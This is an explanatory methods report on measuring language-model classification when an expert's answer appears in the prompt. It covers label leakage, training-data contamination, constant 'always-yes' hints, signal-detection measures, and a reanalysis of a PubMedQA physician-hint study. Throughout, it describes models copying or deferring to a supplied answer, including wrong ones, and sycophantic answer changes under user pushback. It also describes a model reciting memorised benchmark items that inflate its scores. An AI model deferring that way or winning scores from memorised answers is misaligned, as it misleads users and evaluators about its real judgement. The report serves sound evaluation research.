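# Expert Labels in the Prompt: Telling Reasoning from Answer Leakage in Language Model Classification

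## Why can a score mislead when the model has been told the expert's answer?

Researchers often use language models to sort cases, such as patients' records or the facts of lawsuits, into a few categories. To measure how well a model does this, they count how often it agrees with an expert's judgement of each case, called the *reference label*. Some studies also put an expert's judgement of the same case into the prompt, the text that the model receives. A high score in such a study may mean that the model judged the cases well, or only that it repeated the judgement in its prompt.

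In *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues gave language models the abstracts of medical papers without their conclusions, each followed by a yes/no question. One of their worked examples asks whether vitamin C can prevent complex regional pain syndrome, a lasting pain condition, in people with wrist fractures. The abstract reports a randomised trial in which the syndrome followed 8 of 328 fractures in the vitamin C group (2.4%) and 10 of 99 in the placebo group (10.1%). The last line of the prompt is "the physician says yes", and the instructions asked the model to "validate or challenge" the physician's answer.

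In one of the conditions that Sayin and colleagues ran, the physician is right about every question. A model can then score 100% by ignoring every abstract and repeating the physician's answer from the last line. It would still score 100% if the abstracts were shuffled and the question about wrists came with a study of gallstones. It would also be following its instructions, since validating a correct answer is the right response.

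### The measures, on a hundred cases

A *hint* is a statement in the prompt that asserts an answer to the case, right or wrong. Sayin and colleagues used 445 questions, and the reference label was "yes" for 62% of them, a share called the *base rate*. To show what a correct hint does to a score, the table compares three ways of answering 100 questions with the same mix, 62 yes-cases and 38 no-cases. The counts in the first row are illustrative.

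| How the model answers | "Yes" to yes-cases (of 62) | "Yes" to no-cases (of 38) | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the abstract, imperfectly | 52 | 8 | 82% | 84% | 21% |
| Always answers "yes" | 62 | 38 | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats a physician who is always right | 62 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the reference label. The *true positive rate* is the share of yes-cases for which the model answers "yes", and the *false positive rate* is the share of no-cases for which it answers "yes".

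The middle row gives the score a classifier would get by always choosing the more common answer. Here, an accuracy of 82% beats that baseline by 20 points, but if 85 of the hundred cases were yes, it would fall 3 points short. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Judging by the Cover*, where they classified benchmark answers by surface features such as length and the number of negations. On two benchmarks, their classifier's accuracy was high, but about the same as it would have been if it had always chosen the more common class. Surface features alone can also raise accuracy above this baseline. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the classes were balanced, so guessing would give 50%, but the same classifier got 68.9% without seeing the questions.

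The always-yes rule is easier to spot from the two rates, because it catches every yes-case and wrongly flags every no-case. Subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate gives *J*, which measures *discrimination*, or how well the answers separate true yes-cases from true no-cases. *J* is 0 for the always-yes rule, about 0.63 for the reader and 1 for the copier. So *J* corrects for the base rate but not for copying. The physician's line separates the cases perfectly, so a model that repeats it does too. Because no statistic computed from the copier's row will reveal the copying, the researcher has to change the prompt to detect it.

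A real model probably does some of each. Let *a* be its accuracy when it answers on its own and *c* the share of cases on which it copies the hint whatever the abstract contains. Assume too that the copying falls evenly on cases it would have got right and cases it would have got wrong. With an always-right physician its accuracy is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

A model with *a* = 82% that copies the expert's answer half the time scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.82 = 91%. A model with *a* = 55% that copies four times in five scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.55, which is also 91%. Someone who sees only the 91% cannot tell a fairly good model from one that, at this base rate, does worse than always answering "yes".

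A *no-hint baseline*, which runs the same cases and prompts with no answer asserted, supplies *a*. This is a large improvement, but it still doesn't show how the hint changed the model's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline. It tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, first alone and then with an expert's reasoning, which listed the correct diagnosis among several candidates. The prompt still told the models to do their own analysis. With the expert's reasoning, the models' lists contained the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. The reasoning may have helped the models work through the case, or they may have copied a diagnosis from the expert's list. Lopez and colleagues think the gain probably comes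 from both, and they found it hard to separate how much came from each.

### What "reasoning" means in such a study

"Reasoning" can mean something modest and testable here, namely that the model's answers depend on the content of the case in the way the task requires. That requirement varies by task. Sayin and colleagues took their questions from *PubMedQA*, a dataset that Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built from research abstracts. The reference label summarises the abstract's conclusion. The prompt leaves that conclusion out, so the model has to infer it from the results, many of which are numbers.

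For the vitamin C question, this means comparing 2.4% with 10.1%. If someone rewrote the abstract so that both groups developed the syndrome at the same rate, a model that reasons in this sense should switch to "no". A model that copies the expert's answer would still say "yes", as would one that answered from what it had learned in training, that vitamin C helps after fractures, without using the figures. The definition doesn't specify what happens inside the model or whether it writes out any steps.

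Psychologists met the same difficulty with Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten. Hans seemed to read, count and add by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, so that fatigue could not explain the failures. Shown a numeral on a card, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums knowing the answers. He was reacting to a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 4 of 14 calendar questions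 correctly in the blind trials, but his keeper was standing by and happened to know those dates, and Hans failed with more remote ones.

### Labels in the prompt and answers in the training data

The keeper is a case of leakage. For language models, *label leakage* is information in the model's input that gives away the reference label and would not be available in the setting where the score is meant to predict performance. The second condition is needed because plenty of legitimate evidence also gives away the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* likens label leakage to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial, where someone finds out which patients got the drug.

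Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three standard classifiers to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using only the diagnostic codes from that stay. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the best classifier ranked the patient who died as higher risk about 98% of the time. But hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, and the influential ones included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care", which a doctor who wants a warning on the first day does not have. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted outcomes within a single admission, and found that 37 (40.2%) had used such codes.

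Whether using a label counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Neighbour's Label* about systems that predict what kind of remark comes next in a conversation. To support a claim that a system works on new conversations, the test must give it no labels from the test conversation. A system claimed to make predictions as a conversation unfolds can use earlier labels, provided they are really known by then.

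Similarly, a tool that screens cases before any doctor sees them will never have the physician's line, so a score obtained with that line is inflated. A tool that gives second opinions will have the line, but physicians are sometimes wrong. A test in which every hint equals the reference label (the *correct-label condition*) therefore still gives the model better information than it will get in use.

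Many writers use "leakage" more broadly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, include any failure to keep training data and test data apart, because it also leads to overestimates of performance. For language models, this failure is commonly called *contamination*. The test items were in the training data, so the model can recall the answers without being given them in the prompt.

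Contamination can be severe. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four models keep generating text after they had answered a test question. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same tests with the correct answers, though none of these appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems and 85% of a set of science questions. When Qin and colleagues marked every recited item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway.

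The two problems need different checks. A researcher can find a hint by reading the prompt and remove it by deleting the line. This doesn't remove memorised answers, so contamination inflates the no-hint baseline as well. In a test with wrong hints, contamination could also make a model seem to judge independently when it resists the hint only because it remembers the answer. Comparing the same model on the same case under two prompts helps, because contamination cannot by itself produce a difference between them. However, Amini and colleagues point out that it may interact with such a difference.

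One task can have both problems. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test of predicting Bitcoin's closing price from other columns of a table. The training data contained test records with the closing price filled in. The input also contained an "adjusted close", which often nearly equals the closing price. A model could therefore reach near-perfect accuracy without forecasting, and we can't tell from the score how much each source contributed.

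### Why the label is there, and what the study can claim

Researchers can have good reasons to put an expert's answer in a prompt. Lopez and colleagues wanted to simulate a consultation, in which doctors share a provisional diagnosis before asking for a colleague's view. Health systems are starting to use models for diagnostic support, so a test of the model alone would miss much of how people will use it.

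Other researchers want explanations. Sayin and colleagues had GPT-4 write plausible arguments for both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, to stand in for a physician's reasons. Others want to measure deference. *ROUNDS* (2026) presented models with the same wrong diagnosis from either a clinician or a lay person, and the clinician's version lowered accuracy more for every model on every dataset.

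Labels can also enter a prompt through solved examples that resemble the case. Amini and colleagues allowed some of these examples to come from the same conversation as the test item. The models then put more probability on the correct label when a remark was of the same kind as the one before it, and less when it was not. Overall accuracy changed by only −5 to +4 percentage points, so the average largely hid these opposite effects.

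Studies with these different purposes tend to report the same figure, accuracy against the reference label, but may use it to make any of three claims.

A claim that the model judges well on its own should rest on the no-hint baseline, compared with the base rate and preferably measured on cases too recent to be in the training data. Accuracy with a correct hint in the prompt is almost irrelevant to that claim.

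A study may instead claim that the model uses advice well, which requires *selective reliance*, meaning that the model follows a hint more often when it is right than when it is wrong. This can't be tested if the physician is always right, so the study also needs wrong hints. The hints can be wrong in every case (the *wrong-label condition*), wrong in a realistic proportion of cases, or a constant "yes" or "no" that is right for some cases and wrong for others. The study also needs the physician's own accuracy as a baseline. If the physician alone is right 85% of the time and the model given the physician's answer is right 84% of the time, using the model slightly lowers accuracy.

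If the claim is instead that the model follows a reference faithfully, then repeating the supplied answer counts as success. When Sayin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to argue for an incorrect answer, it succeeded only if it argued for that answer. A physician who is always right still makes a poor test of this claim, because a model that ignored the physician and read the abstracts well would also score highly. To tell whether the model followed the physician's label or its own reading, the researcher needs cases where the two disagree.

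## What do always-yes and always-no prompts reveal?

The term "always-yes baseline" has more than one meaning. It can mean the rule of answering "yes" to every case, which needs no language model and measures only the base rate. It can also mean instructing a model to answer "yes" whatever it reads. A model that follows this instruction also scores the base rate. Any other score means that the model did not follow the instruction or that the software misread its answers, and the researcher learns little about the model's judgement from either.

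"Always-yes" can also refer to a *constant hint*, where every prompt contains the same line, such as "the physician says yes", but still asks the model to judge the case. An always-no run uses "the physician says no" instead. Such runs can help separate judging from copying, because the model has both a case to read and an answer to copy.

A physician's hint that says "yes" for every patient gives no information about which patients are yes-cases. If 120 of 200 cases are yes-cases, the chance that a given case is one is 60% both before and after reading the hint. Suppose a model then answers "yes" to 95% of the yes-cases and 70% of the no-cases. The hint cannot explain the 25-point gap, because it was the same for both groups, so the gap must come from the cases themselves. The model may have reasoned about them, but it might also have remembered them from training, or the case text might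 give away the label.

With correct labels this argument fails, because the hint is "yes" on exactly the yes-cases and "no" on exactly the no-cases.

### Four results from two runs

Each case can come with one of two hints, "yes" or "no". The correct-label condition gives yes-cases the hint "yes" and no-cases the hint "no", and the wrong-label condition swaps them. Every prompt in these two conditions therefore also occurs in the always-yes or always-no run, so a researcher who has those two runs can assemble the correct-label and wrong-label results without running the model again. The correct-label result combines the yes-cases from the always-yes run with the no-cases from the always-no run. The wrong-label result combines the remaining cases from both runs.

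An invented example with 120 yes-cases and 80 no-cases shows how this works:

| Run | Yes-cases right (of 120) | No-cases right (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| Always-yes | 114 | 24 | 69% |
| Always-no | 30 | 76 | 53% |
| Correct labels | 114 | 76 | 95% |
| Wrong labels | 30 | 24 | 27% |

The two constant runs contain 400 answers between them, and the correct-label and wrong-label runs contain the same 400 answers, sorted differently. The number of right answers must therefore be the same as well. Dividing by the number of cases gives an identity that holds for any task with two answers:

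accuracy(correct) + accuracy(wrong) = accuracy(always-yes) + accuracy(always-no).

In the example, 95% + 27% = 69% + 53%.

The correct-label condition combines the yes-cases from the always-yes run with the no-cases from the always-no run, which makes its 95% look much less impressive. The model answered "yes" to 170 of the 200 cases in the always-yes run and "no" to 166 of them in the always-no run, so it got most of the yes-cases right in the first and most of the no-cases right in the second.

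The identity is exact under three assumptions. The wording must match character for character, so that a yes-case has the same prompt in the correct-label run as in the always-yes run. Each case also needs a separate prompt, because a model given twenty cases in one conversation might be influenced by the physician saying "yes" twenty times, a pattern that would not appear in a correct-label run. Finally, the model must always give the same answer to the same prompt.

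Real models often break the last assumption because they choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by the *temperature*. The identity then holds on average, but four measured accuracies may not satisfy it exactly. If every answer were a coin toss, the two sides of the identity would typically differ by about 7 percentage points on 200 cases, though most models' answers vary far less than that. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, and the setting should be the same in every run, whatever it is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials with three models and found that temperature changed both how well they told right answers from wrong ones and how readily they committed to an answer.

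The identity is also an easy way to check published figures. If four accuracies fail to balance by more than rounding and chance can explain, something else differed between the runs, perhaps the prompt, the set of cases or how the software read the answers. The twelve sets of four accuracies that Sayin and colleagues published for bare yes/no hints all balance to within a percentage point.

### Discrimination and the threshold for "yes"

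In both the always-yes and always-no runs, the model's answers shifted towards the hint and separated the yes-cases from the no-cases less well. *J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, fell from 0.50 without a hint to 0.25 in the always-yes run and 0.20 in the always-no run. *J* also falls when a model merely becomes much more or much less willing to answer "yes", so these drops don't establish that the hint destroyed at least half of the model's ability to tell the cases apart.

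Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these two effects. It assumes that each case gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes". Yes-cases give more on average, but the amounts vary, so the evidence from the two kinds of case forms two overlapping bell curves. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. As Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, *d′* ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The *criterion* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

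*d′* = *z*(true positive rate) − *z*(false positive rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(true positive rate) + *z*(false positive rate)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.75) is about 0.67 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64. The criterion is negative when the model answers "yes" on weak evidence and positive when it answers "yes" only on strong evidence. For the always-yes run, *d′* is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12, and the criterion is −½ × (1.64 + 0.52) = −1.08.

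| Run | True positive rate | False positive rate | *J* | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| Always-yes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Always-no | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.97 | +1.16 |
| Correct labels | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.29 | 0.00 |

The always-yes hint lowered the model's sensitivity (*d′*) by about a sixth but halved *J*. If the hint had moved only the threshold and left *d′* at 1.35, *J* would still have fallen to 0.30. Most of the fall in *J* therefore comes from *response bias*, a tendency to give one answer whatever the case contains. The last row shows that *d′* can also mislead. Correct labels give a *d′* of 3.29, which would normally indicate an excellent judge, but this value comes entirely from two runs in which the model was mediocre. Neither *d′* nor *J* can detect a hint that varies with the truth.

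Which measure matters more depends on the use. *J* describes the answers as the model gives them, while *d′* describes how much the model still gets from the case, some of which a user might recover by correcting the threshold. *d′* also assumes two bell curves of equal width, and it cannot be computed when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. Adding half a case to each count is a common fix. Reporting the two rates as well is safest, because readers can calculate both measures from them.

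Real models differ in this way. Dong and colleagues looked at a test in which a model must decide whether to call a software tool. On it, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini got almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on yes-cases and the accuracy on no-cases, so these scores correspond to a *J* of about 0.30 and 0.28.) But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, so it needs a lower threshold, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have, so it needs a higher one.

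*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles a constant hint. Models were asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and the prompt stated how common AI texts were. This base rate described the whole set of texts, so it could not help the models tell them apart, but it could still justify a shift towards one answer. Models without the later training that turns them into assistants shifted less than the stated figure warranted, and most of the models with that training shifted more than it warranted.

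### Wording can move the threshold without any hint

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a habit called *acquiescence bias*. If language models did the same, a plain yes/no question would already act as a weak always-yes hint.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on nine classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had a neutral version, which offered two named options, and a yes/no version, which asked whether the first option was right. In English, all five models rejected the first option 31% to 203% more often in the yes/no version, which is the opposite of acquiescence. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

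Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether or not it means disagreement, but this conclusion rests on the wrong comparison. It draws on a further version of the prompt, "Do you disagree that ...?", in which "no" means accepting the first option. Four of the five models answered "no" to this version more often than they had rejected the first option in the neutral version. A consistent model would answer "no" as often as it had accepted the first option in the neutral version, and every model fell well short of that. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the first option 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version but answered "no" to only 1,390 of the "disagree" questions. These counts look more like a lean towards rejecting the proposition under either wording.

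Other tests suggest that the bias has no universal direction. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, by Bhatt and Ivanova, covers 16 open models from four families. On bare questions about general knowledge, all four families leaned towards "yes". On questions that followed a sentence of context, three of the four leaned towards "no". Adding two worked examples to the prompt also reversed the direction for some families. In contrast, *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it covers.

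A preference for "yes" is hard to interpret partly because "yes" is a word, an option printed in a certain place, and a verdict in favour of something. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these independently using moral dilemmas, testing ten frontier models in 23 configurations. Every configuration had at least one bias of this kind. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and weakly favoured the option printed last, but had no clear preference between the verdicts. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost the opposite pattern. It would have passed a test that only reversed the question, yet it preferred the affirmative verdict even when neutral labels such as "A" and "B" replaced the words.

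The no-hint baseline is therefore not a neutral point for constant hints. A model's threshold may start far from the middle, and an always-yes hint may move it closer or further away. Reversing the question helps explain the threshold's starting position. Dong and colleagues did this by also asking "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant using it. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for the word "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still biased against using the tool, whether "yes" or "no" meant using it.

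Changing the prompt moved models' threshold for approval in a test of scientific judgement. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and removed the results. Twelve models judged whether the methods were sound, with labels based on the paper reviewers' soundness scores. With a standard prompt, they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When a stricter prompt told them to default to "low soundness" unless the idea and design were clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

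Average *J* barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.16. The stricter prompt replaced one kind of error with another and did little for the models' ability to tell good proposals from bad. The false positive rate improved greatly, but accuracy fell from about 64% to 54%, largely because 58% of the proposals were sound and the models now rejected most of them. Either figure alone would have been misleading. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so their labels are imperfect, but Ho and colleagues found the same pattern on 327 proposals that experts had judged from the plan alone.

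Hints can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Replacing "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average, and by 32 points for Claude Fable 5. When the user instead said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both versions tell the model what the user prefers, so a researcher's choice between them as an always-yes hint could determine whether they conclude that newer models resist hints or that nearly all models follow them.

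The wording of the neutral question also matters. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and the hint was "I should go with Luna, right?", the average drop was 17 points. Parikh therefore recommends comparing cues within the same sentence. Always-yes and always-no prompts fit this advice well because they differ in a single word, so comparing them shows how much the asserted answer matters. A no-hint baseline is still needed to tell whether one of the hints caused most of the difference between them. But both hinted prompts add a whole sentence to the baseline, so some of their difference from it may come from the extra text.

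### When discrimination rises

A constant prompt often lowers *J*, as in the invented example, but it can also raise *J* in two quite different ways.

A stricter prompt can correct a bad threshold. With the standard prompt in *SoundnessBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 97.2% of the sound proposals and 71.8% of the unsound ones, for a *J* of 0.25. With the stricter prompt it approved 66.4% and 27.8%, and *J* rose to 0.39. But *d′* fell from 1.33 to 1.01. On the bell-curve model, this means Claude Opus 4.6 became slightly worse at telling the proposals apart, and its answers improved only because the criterion moved from −1.24 to nearly zero. The fall in *d′* is weak evidence, though, because it depends on the shape of the curves far from the centre. GPT-5.4 started with a better threshold, but under the stricter prompt it rejected every proposal, so its *J* fell from 0.39 to 0 and *d′* could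 no longer be computed.

The other way is for the prompt to change what the model does with the case. Take the same 120 yes-cases and 80 no-cases, and an invented model that answers hastily unless someone offers an opinion, which leads it to check its work:

| Run | Yes-cases right (of 120) | No-cases right (of 80) | Accuracy | *J* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 78 | 52 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.77 |
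| Always-yes | 102 | 52 | 77% | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Always-no | 78 | 68 | 73% | 0.50 | 1.42 |

Now *J* and *d′* both rise, whichever answer the physician gives. The correct-label accuracy is (102 + 68) / 200 = 85%, and the wrong-label accuracy is (78 + 52) / 200 = 65%, the same as without a hint. In the constant runs, the hint contains no information about which cases are yes, so the improvement has to come from better use of the case. Those runs are 12 and 8 points above the baseline, a smaller improvement than the 20 points suggested by the correct-label score.

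Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that the same sentence can lead one model to check its answer and another to change it without checking. They had models answer a question, then sent a message disputing the answer. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies when it was not challenged. Under four of the six polite challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without any visible work, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it changed correct answers more readily than wrong ones. These challenges differ from constant hints because they came after an answer and depended on it.

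### A simple model of copying

The earlier formula for an always-right physician rests on a simple model of copying. Wrong labels fit into it too, since a language model that copies them is always wrong. With λ for the probability of copying (*c* in the earlier formula) and *a* for accuracy without a hint:

accuracy(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) × *a*

accuracy(wrong) = (1 − λ) × *a*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves λ. So the difference between correct-label and wrong-label accuracy estimates how often the model copies the label, and we don't need to know how accurate it is on its own. In the first example, λ = 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68.

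We can test the model against the no-hint baseline, which it did not use. With λ = 0.68 and *a* = 0.75, it predicts 92% accuracy with correct labels and 24% with wrong ones. The language model actually scored 95% and 27%, 3 points higher than predicted in both conditions. We can tell from this small gap where the copying took place.

Suppose the language model never deliberately contradicted a hint. Then it followed the hint in both directions on 136 cases and gave the same answer under both hints on the other 64. Of those 64 answers, 54 (84%) were right. If it gave the same 64 answers without a hint, it must have got 96 of the other 136 cases (71%) right on its own. Under these assumptions, it kept its own answer more often when that answer was right, which the copying model rules out because it treats copying as equally likely in every case.

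The copying model also makes a prediction about discrimination. Copied answers do not separate the cases at all, so *J* in a constant run should be (1 − λ) times its no-hint value, or 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.16. If the hint only moves the threshold, *J* should be 0.30 in the always-yes run and 0.28 in the always-no run. The values in the example, 0.25 and 0.20, lie between these predictions, so they leave open whether a hint replaces the evidence from the case, as in the copying model, or the language model weighs the two together, as in the threshold model.

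For small models, the best evidence favours weighing. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". They sampled 200 to 500 answers per question, with and without the hint, to estimate how the hint changed *p*, the probability of answering X. On average, the hint added a roughly constant amount to the *log-odds* of X, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), for answers whose probability without the hint was between 10% and 90%.

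The copying model makes a different prediction from one in which a hint adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If that amount is 2, about the size of the effect in the dog example, an answer with a probability of 10% rises to 45%, one with 50% rises to 88%, and one with 90% rises to 98.5%. Copying would produce these increases only if λ were 0.39 for the first answer, 0.76 for the second and 0.85 for the third. These models therefore seem to "copy" a hint more often when they already found it plausible. This would also explain why the fixed answers in the invented example were unusually accurate, as long as the model's confidence is related to its accuracy.

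Guo and colleagues also found that some questions were much more susceptible than others, whoever gave the hint. The shifts caused by a friend's hint and by the dog's hint had correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. An estimate of λ therefore describes a model on a particular set of cases. The same model would probably have a higher λ on cases where it was less sure of its answers.

For a language model with deterministic output, correct minus wrong accuracy is the share of cases in which the model follows both the correct and the wrong hint, minus the share in which it contradicts both. This holds even when the copying model is false. A value of zero might therefore mean that the model ignores hints, or that it follows both hints as often as it contradicts both. The value can also be negative, which a copying probability cannot be. With one arrangement of the worked examples in the prompt, a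 model that Sayin and colleagues tested scored 22% with correct labels and 79% with wrong ones, so λ is −0.57.

### Wrong labels and tasks with more than two answers

That 79% doesn't necessarily show independent judgement in the wrong-label condition, even though the physician was always wrong. In a yes/no task, labels that are always wrong reveal as much as labels that are always right. Anyone who knows they are wrong can score 100% by reversing them, without reading the cases.

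One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. With 120 yes-cases and 80 no-cases, a correct label supplies 0.97 bits, enough to remove all uncertainty about the answer. A label that is always wrong supplies the same amount, and a constant hint supplies none.

The model still has to detect that the labels are wrong. A single prompt with one hint doesn't reveal this, but worked examples in which the assistant keeps disagreeing with the physician might. With constant hints, reversing the labels doesn't help. A model that always reverses the physician's label will answer "no" to everything in an always-yes run, and its *J* will be 0, the same as for a model that always copies.

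Some evidence suggests that small models make poor use of a source that they are told is usually wrong. Guo and colleagues told two of their models how accurate the source was, from 0% to 100%. With four options, chance accuracy is 25%, so a rational reader should move away from the hinted answer when the source's accuracy is lower than that. Both models still moved towards it on average, even at 0%. They did move away when the hint was "the answer is not (X)", so they could use an explicit negative hint but did not infer one from the source's low accuracy.

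With more than two possible answers, a wrong label reveals much less about the correct one. With four equally common answers, a correct label supplies 2 bits of information, while a label chosen at random from the three wrong answers supplies only about 0.4 bits because it rules out one option. A high score with wrong labels is therefore better evidence that the model used the case.

The identity also extends to such tasks. With *K* possible answers there are *K* constant runs, one for each answer. Every case then comes once with its correct label and *K* − 1 times with a wrong one, so

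sum of the *K* constant accuracies = accuracy(correct) + (*K* − 1) × average accuracy(wrong),

where the average covers every wrong label for every case. If correct labels give 90% and wrong ones 50%, for example, the four constant runs of a four-answer task must average (90% + 3 × 50%) / 4 = 60%. A study that tries only one wrong label per case, chosen at random, will match this on average rather than exactly. The estimate of λ is still correct minus wrong accuracy.

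*J* and *d′* need two categories, so the researcher has to compute them for one answer at a time, counting the hinted answer as "yes" and all the others as "no". This leaves out how well the model chooses among the other answers, which is worth checking separately. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a hint towards one option left the relative probabilities of the other three almost unchanged. If a model preferred B to C by three to one without a hint, it still did so by about three to one with a hint towards A. With enough repeated answers to each question, a researcher can therefore compare the model's choices among the unhinted options with those in the no-hint baseline to see whether the hint changed how the model read the question.

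## What happened when one study ran all the conditions?

Sayin and colleagues tested whether a language model can correct a physician who has made a mistake, and presented the study at a workshop on clinical language processing in June 2024. They ran a no-hint baseline and conditions with simulated physicians who were always right, were always wrong, always said "yes" or always said "no", but they did not run a placebo prompt.

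The study took yes/no questions from PubMedQA and dropped the few whose answer was "maybe", which left 445. It tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama2, Mistral and Meditron, which its developers trained further on medical text.

The prompts also contained four worked examples, in which a physician gave an answer and an assistant replied with the correct one. In the vitamin C example, the physician wrongly says "no" and the assistant answers "yes". The physician says "yes" twice and "no" twice, and each answer is right once and wrong once, so together the examples give no reason to trust or distrust the physician. Sayin and colleagues arranged the examples in four orders, which they call scenarios.

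The baseline used the same four abstracts as examples, but without the physician's answers. Its instructions also differed, because it had no physician's answer to "validate or challenge". So the baseline differed from the other runs by more than the final hint.

### Physicians who only say "yes" or "no"

The accuracies below, in per cent, are from the paper. The last column is this report's calculation of correct plus wrong minus always-yes minus always-no, which should be zero by the identity derived earlier. Other calculations from these figures are also this report's, unless the text credits them to Sayin and colleagues.

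| Scenario | Model | No hint | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Always-yes | Always-no | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meditron | 81 | 22 | 79 | 38 | 62 | +1 |
| 1 | Llama2 | 80 | 84 | 57 | 70 | 71 | 0 |
| 1 | Mistral | 84 | 43 | 95 | 75 | 64 | −1 |
| 2 | Meditron | 83 | 97 | 7 | 66 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | Llama2 | 81 | 96 | 14 | 71 | 40 | −1 |
| 2 | Mistral | 84 | 70 | 85 | 80 | 74 | +1 |
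| 3 | Meditron | 85 | 54 | 51 | 49 | 55 | +1 |
| 3 | Llama2 | 79 | 91 | 19 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | Mistral | 84 | 47 | 95 | 77 | 65 | 0 |
| 4 | Meditron | 84 | 85 | 37 | 62 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | Llama2 | 79 | 83 | 52 | 70 | 65 | 0 |
| 4 | Mistral | 84 | 66 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 0 |

Every row balances to within a point, so the four runs probably did use the same prompts and questions, and we can combine them.

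Llama2 in scenario 2 is a clear case of copying. It scored 81% without a hint, 96% with correct labels, and 14% when the physician was always wrong. The difference between the last two scores gives a copying rate of 82%. A model that copied at that rate, and otherwise answered as it did without a hint, would score 97% with correct labels and 15% with wrong ones, close to Llama2's actual results.

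The constant runs show that Llama2 followed "no" even more readily than "yes", a difference that the single copying rate averages over despite its good fit. When the physician always said "no", Llama2 scored 40%, barely more than the 38% it would have got by answering "no" to everything. Combining the runs puts its *J* at about 0 with the "no" hint, meaning its answers hardly separated the yes-cases from the no-cases, and at about 0.25 with the "yes" hint. Its 81% accuracy without a hint implies a *J* of at least 0.5.

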